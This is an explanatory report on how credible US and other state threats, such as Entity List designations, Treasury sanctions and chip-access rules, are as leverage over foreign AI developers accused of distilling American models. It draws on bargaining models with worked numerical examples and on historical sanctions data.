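# How credible are state threats as leverage over foreign AI developers

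## What governments threaten foreign AI developers with

On 22 July 2026 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote on X that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" when Chinese firms copy American AI models covertly and on an industrial scale, to the point of theft. He was referring to distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a more capable one. Foreign organisations on the US Commerce Department's Entity List can receive US-controlled goods and technology only under licence.

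According to Trivium China's *US and China to clash over Chinese open models* (2026), the post sharpened an earlier warning. Governments make threats like this because they have few other ways to influence an AI developer in another country. They cannot inspect the company and have little hope of getting a result by taking its managers to court, but they can often make it harder for the company to buy chips, move money or reach customers. How much leverage this gives a government depends on whether it carries out the threat, whether the threat changes what the company does even if it is never carried out, and how much it weakens the government's later threats when a company ignores one without consequence.

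### Senders, targets and two kinds of threat

The sender is the government or body that makes a threat, and the target is the developer or state whose behaviour the sender wants to change. The threat stage lasts from when the sender makes the threat until it imposes a penalty, a step called imposition. If the target does not comply and the sender does nothing, the threat is unenforced.

A threat is credible when the target expects the sender to carry it out if the target does not comply, so a bluff may work and a sender that fully intends to act may convince nobody. The target's belief depends partly on the sender's reputation, meaning what others expect of it based on its past actions. To work, a threat also needs assurance, the implied promise that the sender will not punish a target that complies, because a company that expects to be blacklisted whatever it does has no reason to give anything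 up.

Compellence is the use of threats to stop or reverse an act, and deterrence is the use of threats to prevent one. Threatening a developer to make it stop distilling is compellence, because it has to abandon something it is already doing and presumably profiting from. Threatening it to keep it from releasing its next model is deterrence, because it can comply by leaving things as they are. Bessent did both in his post, telling Moonshot, a Chinese developer that the administration had just accused of copying Anthropic's Fable model, to stop and everyone else not to start.

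Successful threats are hard to count because a company that shelves a release for fear of sanctions has little reason to say so, and outsiders cannot tell it apart from a company whose model was late or disappointing. Releases that went ahead despite a threat are public, so a simple tally understates how often threats work. The count can also be too high if a government takes credit for preventing a release that nobody had planned.

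Compellence is easier to observe, but a selection effect distorts the evidence because targets likely to yield do so early, leaving sanctions to fall mostly on the stubborn ones. Even the TIES dataset, which covers 1,412 sanctions cases from 1945 to 2005 and includes threats as well as imposed penalties, cannot capture plans that targets dropped because they expected a threat.

### The Entity List

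Being placed on the US Entity List cuts a company off from supplies. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first published the list in February 1997 to warn exporters about buyers who might divert goods to programmes for weapons of mass destruction. According to BIS's *Entity List*, the grounds for listing later widened to include activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests.

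A company has better political than legal grounds for doubting the threat of being put on the Entity List, because the legal test is loose. Under BIS's *§ 744.11 License requirements that apply to entities*, officials need "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that a foreign organisation has taken part in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. The regulation's examples range from supporting terrorism to obstructing American checks on how a buyer uses exported goods. They do not include copying an AI model, but they are only illustrative. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, which argues for sanctions, calls the threshold relatively low and finds that the public evidence on distillation appears to meet it. It also cites a partial precedent,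 BIS's listing of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI in January 2025, though that was for helping to modernise China's military.

A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury takes the decisions. Two features of its procedure, both visible in BIS's *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List* (2025), a rule that listed 32 organisations, matter a good deal for threats:

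- BIS can list a company without prior notice or public comment. The 2025 rule took effect on 12 September, four days before its scheduled publication in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The law therefore provides no threat stage at all, and any warning beforehand is a political choice.
- The committee adds a name by majority vote but removes one only by unanimous vote. A listed company can ask in writing for removal, and BIS may agree if the company has stopped the offending conduct and is unlikely to resume it. One department's objection is enough to keep it on the list. That makes for weak assurance, at least once imposition has happened.

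Once a company is listed, anyone who wants to send it the items named in its entry, often everything subject to US export rules, needs a licence. The requirement also covers re-exports from third countries and, for some advanced computing firms, certain foreign-made products. Officials generally review applications with a presumption of denial, though BIS says exporters "can always apply for a license".

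A listed AI developer mainly loses access to chips, followed by American software and the goodwill of American suppliers. The harm depends on what the company could legally buy before the listing. In January 2026 the administration moved from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for licenses to sell two advanced chips, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, to Chinese commercial buyers. A listing with a presumption of denial would reverse that change for the listed company, so easing the policy made the threat somewhat stronger.

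Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* said that listing Chinese labs would effectively cut off US access without a licence. But the regulation controls only what goes to the listed company, and downloading a model from that company is not an export. A listing could still come close to cutting off access in practice, because cloud providers and model platforms with commercial ties to a listed lab would have to screen their dealings with it, and some might prefer to drop it.

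The clearest gap is that listing a company does not automatically restrict its subsidiaries. Just Security cites findings by Kharon, a risk intelligence company, that listed Chinese technology firms have set up new, unrestricted subsidiaries within weeks. BIS issued a rule in September 2025 that automatically extended listings to companies at least half owned by listed ones, then suspended it for a year as part of a trade truce with China. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027.

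The Commerce Department most recently used the list against a large Chinese technology group on 24 November 2026, when it added Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, and six companies tied to the Singapore-based firm Megaspeed over suspected diversion of AI chips to China. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties* that Alibaba denies Apex diverted any chips and intends to fight the decision. According to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026), investigators asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed in May 2025. Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no-sell" list the next month, so Megaspeed lost its chip supplier about seventeen months before the government imposed any restrictions on it.

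### Financial sanctions

Treasury sanctions go much further than a listing, cutting off money and contracts. They usually rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president block a foreign company's property after declaring a national emergency. Once the Treasury has named the company, American banks and businesses must freeze any of its property they hold and stop dealing with it. Because dollar payments mostly pass through American banks, the company also largely loses the use of the dollar. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* lists payments, hosting arrangements and licensing relationships among the dealings that blocking would disrupt.

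Blocking also automatically covers any company at least half owned by a blocked one, so the target cannot avoid it by working through a subsidiary. If the president's order allows it, the Treasury can then penalise foreign firms that support the target. A cloud company in Malaysia, for example, would have to choose between one Chinese customer and its own access to the American financial system. The threat can therefore work through companies that are not part of the dispute but want to avoid the risk.

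The United States also uses milder measures of the same kind. The Treasury restricts American investment in a list of companies that it links to China's military or surveillance industries. The Pentagon keeps a separate list of "Chinese military companies", which limits their role in defence procurement and damages their reputation with other customers. The administration added Alibaba and the carmaker BYD to the Pentagon's list in June 2026 (Frontado, 2026, *US adds Alibaba, BYD and other Chinese tech champions*).

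Almost all of these powers are discretionary. A bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved on 22 April 2026 would have the government name foreign firms that extract American models in this way, and would say that the president "may" block their property. Just Security defends that wording, arguing that a president who can postpone sanctions or make them conditional on conduct has more to bargain with than one whom the law obliges to impose them. The argument is sound as far as it goes, but a target may also expect a president who can hold back to do so, which makes the threat less credible than one the president must carry out.

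### Rented computing power, fines and blocked apps

A developer that cannot buy chips can rent them in a data centre abroad, and Chinese developers have done so, notably in South-East Asia. A BIS rule in force since 19 November 2026 targets this practice. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence for advanced chips going into data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule applies to Chinese companies as a class, whether or not they distil anything. Unless Washington offers licences in return for better conduct, the rule probably gives it little leverage over any one company, because a company that has already lost its rented chips can no longer be threatened with losing them.

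Other governments control few chips and no reserve currency, but their countries may have many users. A regulator in a large market can fine a developer, order internet providers to block its service, or tell Apple and Google to remove its app from their stores. These penalties reduce a developer's revenue and access to users, and they do more damage in larger markets. Fines are hard to collect from a company with no office or assets in the country, so regulators often have to back a fine with the threat of a block.

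### Distillation and open weights

In distillation, a developer sends many prompts to a strong "teacher" model and trains a "student" model to reproduce the answers. The student picks up part of the teacher's ability for a fraction of the cost. Developers routinely do this with their own models. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model in breach of that competitor's terms. In February 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. When Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours.

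Distillation is an awkward basis for a threat. Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, called legitimate distillation vital to open innovation and the "large-scale, covert" kind unacceptable, but did not say where the line between them falls. Just Security concedes that it is unsettled whether outputs extracted in this way count as trade secrets. The government making the threat also cannot easily check compliance, because the networks that supply the accounts mix distillation traffic with unrelated requests. It might fail to recognize that a company had stopped, or mistake better-hidden traffic for compliance.

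Releasing a model openly raises a harder problem because the developer cannot take it back. Training a model produces a very large set of numbers, its weights, and anyone who has the weights can run the model. Some developers keep them private and sell access. Others, including several leading Chinese developers, publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. The developer can delete the files from its own site, but copies elsewhere keep working without any contact with the developer, and their owners can modify them or strip out the safeguards.

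A threat against an open-weight release must therefore work before the release. Afterwards, a penalty can punish the company and perhaps make it more cautious about its next model, but it cannot undo the release. The penalty may also hurt the sender's own side more as more people adopt the model, and developers can see this. Just Security points out that blocking a Chinese developer would raise hard questions for American firms that have built products on its open-weight models.

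### Why a company is a different target from a state

Most statistics on sanctions describe threats by one state against another, but a company is in some respects easier to hurt. It has its own revenue, suppliers and users, and it may depend on a single chipmaker. It cannot raise taxes to cover losses or retaliate with export controls. Just Security proposes sanctions on individual executives and engineers, who may care more about foreign travel and bank accounts than their employer does. A developer that sells mostly at home and buys few American chips has little to lose. Unlike a state, a company can also avoid sanctions by registering a subsidiary, renting machines in another country or carrying its training data there on hard drives.

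A developer's home government may also shield it from foreign threats. By June 2026 a US interagency panel had approved blacklisting DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than a hundred other Chinese firms, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). That same month Beijing barred exports of goods with military uses to ten American companies, including two rare-earth producers. *China adds 10 US entities to export control list* (Global Times, 2026), a report in a Chinese state newspaper, quotes the commerce ministry calling this a response to Washington's longer list of Chinese military companies. American AI developers sell little in China, so when Beijing retaliates on behalf of its own developers, it hits American firms outside the dispute.

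A home government can also pressure its own companies. In July Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to some Chinese AI technology, according to Semafor's *US could sanction top Chinese AI models* (2026). A Chinese developer that had ignored every American warning would find it much harder to disobey such an order from Beijing.

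## Why a target gives in and why a sender backs down: the bargaining models

If we set aside the developer's home government for now, a threat is a contest between one sender and one company, each trying to guess what the other will do. Political scientists mostly study that contest as a bargaining game. One widely cited version comes from an unpublished 1999 conference paper by T. Clifton Morgan and A. C. Miers. Morgan and Kobayashi (2021) set it out in full in *Talking to the Hand*.

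### Three moves

The game begins after the sender has made its threat.

1. The target yields or holds out. If it yields, the sender gets what it wanted and the game ends.
2. If the target holds out, the sender imposes the penalty or backs down. Backing down ends the game.
3. Once the sender has imposed the penalty, the target either complies, in which case the sender lifts it, or stands firm and lives with it indefinitely.

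Each side's payoff is zero if it gives up the disputed issue and nobody imposes a penalty. Getting its way is worth $\sigma$ to the sender and $\tau$ to the target. A permanent penalty reduces the sender's payoff by $c_S$ and the target's by $c_T$. If the target complies after the sender imposes the penalty, each side loses only a fraction of that amount, $\beta$ for the sender and $\alpha$ for the target.

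| Outcome | Sender gets | Target gets |
|---|---|---|
| Target yields to the threat | $\sigma$ | $0$ |
| Sender backs down | $0$ | $\tau$ |
| Target complies after imposition | $\sigma - \beta c_S$ | $-\alpha c_T$ |
| Target stands firm | $-c_S$ | $\tau - c_T$ |

A weak target would comply once the penalty was in force, because its payoff from complying, $-\alpha c_T$, is higher than its payoff from resisting, $\tau - c_T$. A tough target never gives in, because it values its conduct above the whole cost of the penalty ($\tau > c_T$). The sender gains by penalising a weak target and loses by penalising a tough one, but it knows only the probability $p$ that the target is weak.

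If the sender knew which targets were tough, it would never have to carry out a threat. It would leave tough targets alone, and weak ones would yield at once because they would expect it to follow through. When the sender can't tell them apart, a weak target can hold out in the hope of being mistaken for a tough one.

### Where the two formulas come from

When enough targets are weak, a weak target in equilibrium holds out some of the time and the sender carries out its threat some of the time, each just often enough to leave the other indifferent between its options. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on alone. If every weak target yielded at once, any company that held out would have to be tough, so the sender would always back down, and weak targets would do better by holding out. If every weak target held out, there would be enough of them to make the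 threat worth carrying out, so the sender would always do so, and weak targets would do better by yielding.

Let $h$ be the probability that a weak target holds out. Out of all targets, a share $ph$ are weak ones holding out and a share $1-p$ are tough ones. If the sender imposes, it gains $\sigma - \beta c_S$ from the weak and loses $c_S$ on the tough. If it backs down it gets zero. So it is indifferent when

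$$ph(\sigma - \beta c_S) = (1-p)c_S, \quad \text{which gives} \quad h = \frac{c_S(1-p)}{p(\sigma - \beta c_S)}.$$

Let $q$ be the probability that the sender imposes when a target holds out. A weak target gets zero by yielding. By holding out it gains $\tau$ if the sender backs down and loses $\alpha c_T$ if the sender imposes, since it will then comply. It is indifferent when

$$(1-q)\tau = q\alpha c_T, \quad \text{which gives} \quad q = \frac{\tau}{\tau + \alpha c_T}.$$

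The probabilities are easier to read as shares, since Commerce Department officials don't choose at random. One is the share of weak developers in the same position that hold out, and the other is the share of holdouts that end up on a list.

### A worked example

Say Washington threatens to put a Chinese developer on the Entity List unless it stops distilling American models. The payoffs are invented, and only their relative size matters. Stopping the distillation is worth $\sigma = 10$ to Washington. A listing costs Washington $c_S = 4$ in lost sales and diplomatic trouble, half of which it avoids if the company soon complies ($\beta = 0.5$). Washington thinks the company is weak with probability $p = 0.6$. For a weak developer, distilling is worth $\tau = 6$, a permanent listing costs $c_T = 20$, and a short one costs 30% of that ($\alpha = 0.3$).

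Then a weak developer holds out with probability $h = (4 \times 0.4)/(0.6 \times 8) = 1/3$, so two-thirds of weak developers yield to the threat. Since 60% of developers are weak, the threat alone works 40% of the time. When a developer holds out, Washington carries out the threat with probability $q = 6/(6+6) = 0.5$.

If Washington fears that Beijing will retaliate, so that $c_S$ doubles to 8, the share of weak developers that hold out rises to 0.89 and the threat works about 7% of the time. Above a cost of about 8.6, the threat never works, because even if every weak developer held out, Washington's gain from the weak ones would not cover its loss on the tough ones. Washington therefore never imposes, and the developers know it.

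| Per 100 disputes (rounded) | $c_S = 4$ | $c_S = 8$ | $c_S = 9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target yields to the threat | 40 | 7 | 0 |
| Sender backs down | 30 | 47 | 100 |
| Sender imposes, target complies | 10 | 27 | 0 |
| Sender imposes, target stands firm | 20 | 20 | 0 |

As the cost rises from 4 to 8, $q$ does not change, even though Washington has more to lose. This is because $q$ is the rate of imposing that keeps a weak developer undecided, and the developer weighs only its own gain and loss. If Washington imposed less than half the time at the higher cost, every weak developer would hold out. With so many weak developers in the pool, imposing would then bring an expected gain of $0.6 \times 6 = 3.6$ against an expected loss of $0.4 \times 8 = 3.2$, so Washington would go back to imposing. The higher cost therefore changes how many companies defy the threat, while the sender's response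 to defiance stays the same until the cost is high enough to make it collapse.

Doubling the target's cost from a listing, $c_T$, makes weak developers no more likely to yield, because $c_T$ does not appear in $h$. It only lets Washington impose the listing less often, a third of the time instead of half. A harsher threat helps by turning tough targets into weak ones. If moving from a listing to full Treasury sanctions raised $p$ from 0.6 to 0.8 at no extra cost to Washington, the threat would work 70% of the time. That is a reason to reserve full sanctions for developers that a listing would barely hurt.

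### Why imposed sanctions look worse than they are

In the first column of the table, 10 of the 30 imposed penalties succeeded. Someone who studied only those 30 cases would think the policy had a poor record, but it changed the company's conduct in 50 of the 100 disputes. Because of this selection effect, they would miss the 40 disputes in which the company changed its conduct and no penalty was imposed.

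Washington gains nothing overall from the penalties it imposes, because it gains 8 from each of the 10 successes and loses 4 on each of the 20 failures. Its entire net gain comes from the 40 companies that yielded to the threat, and they yielded because Washington imposes penalties half the time when others hold out. A government that stopped imposing penalties because doing so never seemed worthwhile would lose the 40 as well. Lacy and Niou, in *Economic Sanctions*, also conclude, from a different game, that sanctions likely to succeed do so at the threat stage and that senders must sometimes impose the rest anyway.

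Read in the other direction, a good record can be a bad sign. When the sender's cost rises to 8, imposed penalties succeed 57% of the time, up from 33%, because so many weak developers now gamble on its backing down. Meanwhile the policy as a whole changes conduct in only a third of disputes. (Morgan and Kobayashi remark that imposed sanctions in this model cannot work more than half the time. On their own formulas that holds only while $c_S(1+\beta)$ is no larger than $\sigma$.)

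Specialists have not settled the question. The predictions about each side's costs fit the TIES data poorly, and *Towards Rationalizing the Use of Economic Sanctions*, which Morgan himself co-wrote with Felbermayr and others, opens with the complaint that the literature has never convincingly explained why governments use sanctions. The selection argument holds up better against these doubts than the claim that the two sides calibrate their moves so finely.

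### When the company misjudges the government

In the Morgan–Miers game, the company knows the government's exact costs and gains. In *When Do (Imposed) Economic Sanctions Work?* (Hovi, Huseby and Sprinz, 2005), the target does not know whether the sender will respond to defiance by doing nothing, imposing a mild penalty, or imposing a severe one.

The bargaining models start from the puzzle of why a company that refuses a demand, knowing all the consequences, would change its mind when they arrive. A threat fails because the target doubts it, prefers the penalty to yielding, or expects punishment whatever it does. In each case, a target that has judged correctly will not comply after sanctions are imposed either, so imposed sanctions work only on a target that got something wrong and then found out.

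Hovi and colleagues' example of a target that mistook a real threat for an empty one is from 1933. Moscow had arrested six British citizens for sabotage and spying, and London threatened to act against Soviet imports if they were tried. The trial went ahead, two of the men went to prison, and a week later Britain imposed an embargo. Talks began by June, and Moscow soon released the prisoners. Hovi and colleagues concede that it is hard to prove the Soviets had thought the threat was empty. The main evidence is how quickly Moscow reversed course.

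When the only possibilities are a severe penalty or nothing, a company holds out if it puts the chance of the severe penalty below $\tau/(\tau + \alpha c_T)$. This is the Morgan–Miers formula for $q$, with $q$ now read as the company's belief, and it comes to 50% in the worked example. Even a mild penalty that could never make the company yield by itself lowers this threshold a little, because it makes defiance less attractive. If the company also saw a 30% chance of a lesser measure that would cost it 2, a 45% chance of the severe penalty would be enough to make it yield.

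A government that intends to impose a severe penalty should therefore say so at the start. Surprise makes the company more likely to comply after the penalty is imposed, but only by making it more likely to defy the government at first, and then both sides bear a penalty they could have avoided. BIS's power to list a company without warning is useful against a smuggler who might hide the goods, but using it to change a developer's behavior gives up the chance that the threat alone would work.

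Hovi and colleagues also include audience costs, the political damage a sender suffers at home if it makes a threat and then backs down. In the Morgan–Miers example, an audience cost of just 1 would cut the share of weak developers holding out from a third to 22% and raise the threat's success rate from 40% to 47%.

### Penalties that are hard to undo

Morgan and Miers left out a third kind of target. It would rather yield than suffer any penalty, but once the sender has imposed one, it would rather live with it than comply. Morgan and Kobayashi call it Type 3, though "locked-in" is more descriptive. Morgan and Miers thought its preferences peculiar, because a sender that uses penalties to apply pressure has little reason to design one it cannot lift.

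A target is locked in when a brief penalty does it nearly as much damage as a permanent one. In the worked example, permanent listing leaves a defiant developer with $6 - 20 = -14$, and complying leaves it with $-20\alpha$. The developer stands firm if $\alpha$ is above 0.7, meaning that giving in would recover less than 30% of the damage.

Morgan and Kobayashi now suspect that such targets are common. A government cuts trade by passing rules for businesses, and those businesses adapt. Cancelling trade worth 3 million dollars a year therefore does not cost anyone that much every year, because the businesses mostly pay a one-time cost of adapting. A developer that loses Nvidia's chips has to rewrite its training software for another maker's hardware and sign new supply contracts. After that, getting off the Entity List is worth much less to it. The list's procedure also weakens the incentive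 to reform, because one department's objection can keep a reformed company listed.

Locked-in targets weaken the threat itself. Washington gets nothing from listing a company that will not comply afterwards. It just pays its 4. So it has reason to back down, the company can work that out, and it may hold out even though it would have yielded had it believed the threat. Lax enforcement gives it a further reason to wait and see. For the threat to be credible, Washington must have something else to gain from imposing, either because backing down would cost more than 4 at home or because other developers are watching. (How far an unenforced threat harms later ones is a separate question with its own models.)

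An open-weight release is the extreme case: once the weights are out, the third move does not exist for that model.

A sender could make its penalties easier to reverse, for example by withdrawing licences for three months at a time, which would leave it something to bargain with afterwards. In the formula for $q$, though, a lower $\alpha$ means the sender has to impose penalties more often. If a short penalty does the developer only a tenth of the harm of a permanent one, Washington has to impose it 75% of the time to keep weak developers undecided, compared with a third of the time if it does six-tenths of the harm.

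### When the sender's own companies undercut the threat

In the models so far, imposing a penalty is a single act. In practice, a government announces a restriction, and then chipmakers, resellers and cloud companies decide how carefully to obey it. *When Are Sanctions Effective?* (Bapat and Kwon, 2014) models this compliance problem. The sender has to enforce its law against its own firms, and every sale it stops may go to a foreign competitor, so a government that cares about its firms' competitiveness will often prefer not to enforce the law strictly.

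They find that sanctions are most likely to succeed when the sender's firm has a moderate share of the target's market. A supplier with a tiny share has little to withhold, and one with a dominant share has so much to lose that its government hesitates to enforce the sanctions. They also find that senders are likely to impose sanctions only when conditions do not favour success.

Easing the rules on Nvidia's H200 strengthened the threat of a listing, but it also made the threat less attractive to carry out, because a listing would destroy the revenue Nvidia gained. A data centre in a third country can also earn good money by renting American chips to a Chinese developer, and may have no quarrel with that developer. Drezner (2000) blames the failures of sanctions by groups of states far more on enforcement problems, namely private sanctions-busting and governments backsliding on their commitments,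 than on bargaining.

Suppliers can also do more than the law requires, as Nvidia did when it dropped Megaspeed long before any listing. That happened under investigation, so it does not show how Nvidia would treat a large customer that nobody was investigating. Still, the fear of becoming the next target counteracts the pull of lost sales that Bapat and Kwon describe, and may outweigh it for a company as exposed to Washington as Nvidia.

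### A company and its government as two targets

When the model includes the company's home government again, the sender faces two parties with different stakes. The company cares about revenue, chips and its managers' freedom to travel. Its government may care about technological independence, or about not seeming to take orders from abroad. Either one can spoil a bargain that the other would accept.

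The mildest way for a home government to interfere with sanctions is to cover the target company's losses. *The Sword and the Shield* (Ahn and Ludema, 2017) models a government that buys part of a company's output and could nationalise the company at some cost. If the output matters enough to the state, the threat to nationalise is credible and the state can take all the company's profits, but it must also absorb the company's losses or lose the supplier. Sanctions on such a company therefore fall on the state's budget, while a company the state could do without keeps its profits and bears the cost of sanctions itself.

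Ahn and Ludema tested this on Russian companies after the United States and the European Union imposed sanctions in 2014. The average sanctioned company lost about a quarter of its revenue, over half its asset value and a third of its staff, compared with similar companies that were not sanctioned. Sanctioned companies that Moscow had already officially classed as strategic largely avoided these losses, but that finding rests on only 40 companies. *The sword and the shield* (2019), a later version of the paper, also reports larger losses in sectors that relied on Western services. A developer that trains on American-owned clouds would belong in such a sector.

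In the worked example, suppose Beijing promises to cover 15 of the 20 that a listing would cost. The developer's own loss falls to 5, less than the 6 it gains from distilling, so a weak target becomes a tough one. If such promises cut the share of weak developers from 60% to 45%, the threat's success rate drops from 40% to about 18%. If the share of weak developers fell below a third, Washington would never impose the listing. Beijing can also raise Washington's cost, $c_S$, by threatening to retaliate, and it need not follow through as long as Washington fears it will. Beijing would probably not shield every developer. It would very likely rescue one that ministries depend on, but perhaps not a start-up with a popular chatbot.

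*The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) examines whether a sender should threaten a company or its government, using the example of ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines. Washington could press the firm to stop selling to China, or press the Dutch government to forbid the sales. The paper models a small country where one industry uses a rival power's technology, which becomes more useful as more firms adopt it.

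The AI equivalent might be a country whose software companies build on Chinese open-weight models while the US government threatens to cut off American cloud services. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that using the Chinese models is worth 10 to the software industry while everyone uses them, but only 6 once most companies have left and shared tools and expertise have declined. American cloud services are worth 7 to the software companies and 2 to the country's banks.

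If Washington threatens the software companies one by one, each gives up the Chinese models, because doing so keeps 7 and loses only 6. But each departure also hurts the other companies, which none of them takes into account. When they all leave, they keep 7 and lose 10, so they would have done better to refuse together. Their government counts the harm to all of them, so it compares 9 with 10 and refuses.

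If American cloud services are instead worth 4 to the software companies and 8 to the banks, threatening the government works better than threatening companies one by one. Threatened individually, the software companies cut their use of Chinese models by only two-thirds, and threatening the banks changes nothing because they weren't using Chinese models anyway. The government weighs the 12 that cloud services are worth to both industries against the 10 that Chinese models are worth to the software companies, and orders the whole software industry to stop using them. Threatening a government therefore lets the sender use its leverage over one industry to change what another does.

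Clayton and colleagues assume that a home government stays passive while a foreign power threatens its firms, and that it cannot retaliate. They call the first assumption "not innocuous", and both are wrong for China. They also assume that a government can order its own companies to do as it likes, which fits China better than it fits the Netherlands. Washington could therefore use everything China buys from the United States as leverage over Beijing to stop one developer's distillation, but that would encourage Beijing to pool its leverage in the same way. The trade truce under which Washington suspended its rule on subsidiaries of listed companies is a rough example of such pooling.

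A home government can also prepare for threats by diversifying its suppliers. In an earlier theoretical paper, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger's *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, a dominant supplier's power rises steeply as it approaches control of the entire supply, so even modest diversification removes much of that power. They estimate that American power rests mainly on financial services and Chinese power on manufacturing. On that logic, Beijing could greatly weaken a chip threat without replacing every Nvidia chip, though a threat to cut a developer off from the dollar would be harder to weaken.

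## What the records of past sanctions threats show

Only past cases can show how often sanctions threats fail and how often governments carry them out. Political scientists mostly take those cases from the Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions (TIES) dataset. Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi (2014), in *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005*, describe how they built its current version. The older standard collection, by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott, contained almost no threats. Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, found that only five of its 116 cases ended before anyone imposed a sanction, which is too few to test the claim that most successes come early.

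### How the researchers built TIES

The research team searched news archives and yearbooks, including Lexis-Nexis, Keesing's Record of World Events and the indexes of the New York Times and the London Times, for words such as "embargoes", "asset freezes" and "aid cuts". They researched and summarized each promising hit. Coders then used the summaries to fill in a fixed list of variables, such as who threatened whom, over what, at what likely cost and with what result. At every stage, two or more people did some of the same work so the team could check how closely they agreed.

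In TIES, a sanction is a step that one or more countries take to limit or end economic relations with another country in order to change its policies. A tariff that only protects domestic industry does not count. Each case has one target but may have several senders, so when the United States and Canada sanctioned India and Pakistan over nuclear proliferation, the coders entered two cases. One policy can therefore produce many cases. After 2000, the United States threatened one country after another to make them sign treaties exempting Americans from prosecution by the International Criminal Court. Those threats make up 71 of the 186 non-trade disputes from 2000 to 2005.

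To count as a threat, an official's statement, a draft bill or a conditional law only has to raise the possibility of sanctions and identify the offending behaviour. Bessent's post about distillation would have counted if he had aimed it at a country.

Threats made through standing laws are recorded differently, with a country entering the data only if it breaks the law. American law in effect threatens every state with sanctions if it sponsors terrorists or tests a nuclear weapon, but most states were never going to do either. Counting each of those states as a success would make threats look far more effective than they are.

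A case ends when the target satisfies the sender, when the sender lifts its sanctions, or when the sender clearly drops the threat. Many threats stop appearing in the news, and the coders close those cases one year after the last report. If a government makes a threat on 15 April 2001 and never mentions it again, the case ends on 15 April 2002, and a new threat a month later starts a new case. A government that repeats the same warning every eighteen months is therefore recorded as making several short, failed threats.

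### Success rates from 27% to 56%

Of the 1,412 cases, 845 ended in sanctions and 567 involved only a threat. The United States was the main sender in a little over 48% of them. China was the target in 3.2%, or about 45 cases. The success rate depends on how one defines success and how one treats the 388 cases that were still running or whose outcome the coders could not establish.

| Definition of success | Successes | Share of all 1,412 cases | Share of the 1,024 with a known outcome |
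|---|---|---|---|
| Target yields, fully or partly | 384 | 27.2% | 37.5% |
| Target yields, or the two sides negotiate a settlement | 576 | 40.8% | 56% |
| Coders judge that the sender did better than the target | 454 | 32.2% | 44% |

The settlements in the middle row are partial successes, because the sender usually had to give something up to get them. For the bottom row, coders scored each side's result on a ten-point scale. They often disagreed about the scores but nearly always agreed about which side had done better, so only the comparison between the two sides is worth using.

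Neither column of percentages is clearly right. The left-hand column counts every unknown outcome as a failure, which is fair for threats that petered out but wrong when the target quietly gave in. The right-hand column assumes the missing cases resemble the known ones. Morgan and colleagues say the cases with no recorded ending tended to be obscure economic disputes. Such disputes probably include many threats that the sender forgot about.

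Of the 576 successes in the middle row, 262 (45%) came at the threat stage and 314 after imposition. The comparison includes many cases with no recorded threat, which could only succeed after imposition, so the higher count after imposition is weaker evidence against the selection argument than it appears.

### How often senders carry out their threats

Senders imposed sanctions in 845 of 1,412 cases, or 60%. This is not the rate at which they carry out their threats, for two reasons, one of which makes the figure too high and the other too low.

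*Success of economic sanctions threats* (Walentek, Broere and colleagues, 2021) reports that 74.6% of the sanctions cases, or about 1,053, include a threat. In the other 359 or so, senders imposed sanctions without any threat that the coders could find. Without those cases, senders imposed sanctions in about 486 of 1,053 cases, or 46%. This figure still includes threats that worked. When a target yields, the sender has no threat left to carry out, so the lack of sanctions doesn't show whether it was bluffing.

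Morgan and Kobayashi deal with both problems by following 625 threats for which TIES has the information they needed.

| Step | Cases | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sender threatens | 625 | |
| Target yields to the threat | 134 | 21.4% of 625 |
| Target does not yield | 491 | |
| Sender imposes | 285 | 58% of 491 |
| Target yields after imposition | 93 | 32.6% of 285 |

The right rate is therefore 58%, which is close to 60% only by coincidence. Out of every 100 threats, about 21 worked at once, 33 led to no sanctions although the target had not yielded, and 46 led to sanctions, of which about 15 then worked.

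The 58% probably understates how often senders carry out their threats. Morgan and Kobayashi count only a target's yielding as success in these figures, so the 491 cases include threats that ended in a negotiated settlement, after which a sender has little reason to impose sanctions. TIES records 262 successes at the threat stage when settlements are counted. The target yielded in at least 134 of those, so at most 128 were settlements. If all 128 were in this sample, senders imposed sanctions in 285 of the remaining 363 cases, or 79%. The true figure for targets that conceded nothing is somewhere between 58% and 79%.

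The chain also gives a fairer view of the selection effect. Of the 227 targets that eventually yielded, 134 (59%) did so before the sender imposed sanctions. The other 93 yielded only afterward, probably because they had bet that the sender was bluffing or had misread the sender.

### A check on 195 American threats

Drezner studied the same question using different data, on American threats over trade barriers, labour standards and environmental protection. These threats leave a paper trail because the law sets an official procedure for them. The trade cases fall under Section 301, the law that lets Washington retaliate against foreign trade practices it considers unfair. The labour cases are threats to withdraw tariff preferences from developing countries. By his sources' standard, a trade or environmental dispute was a success only if the target changed its laws and then enforced them.

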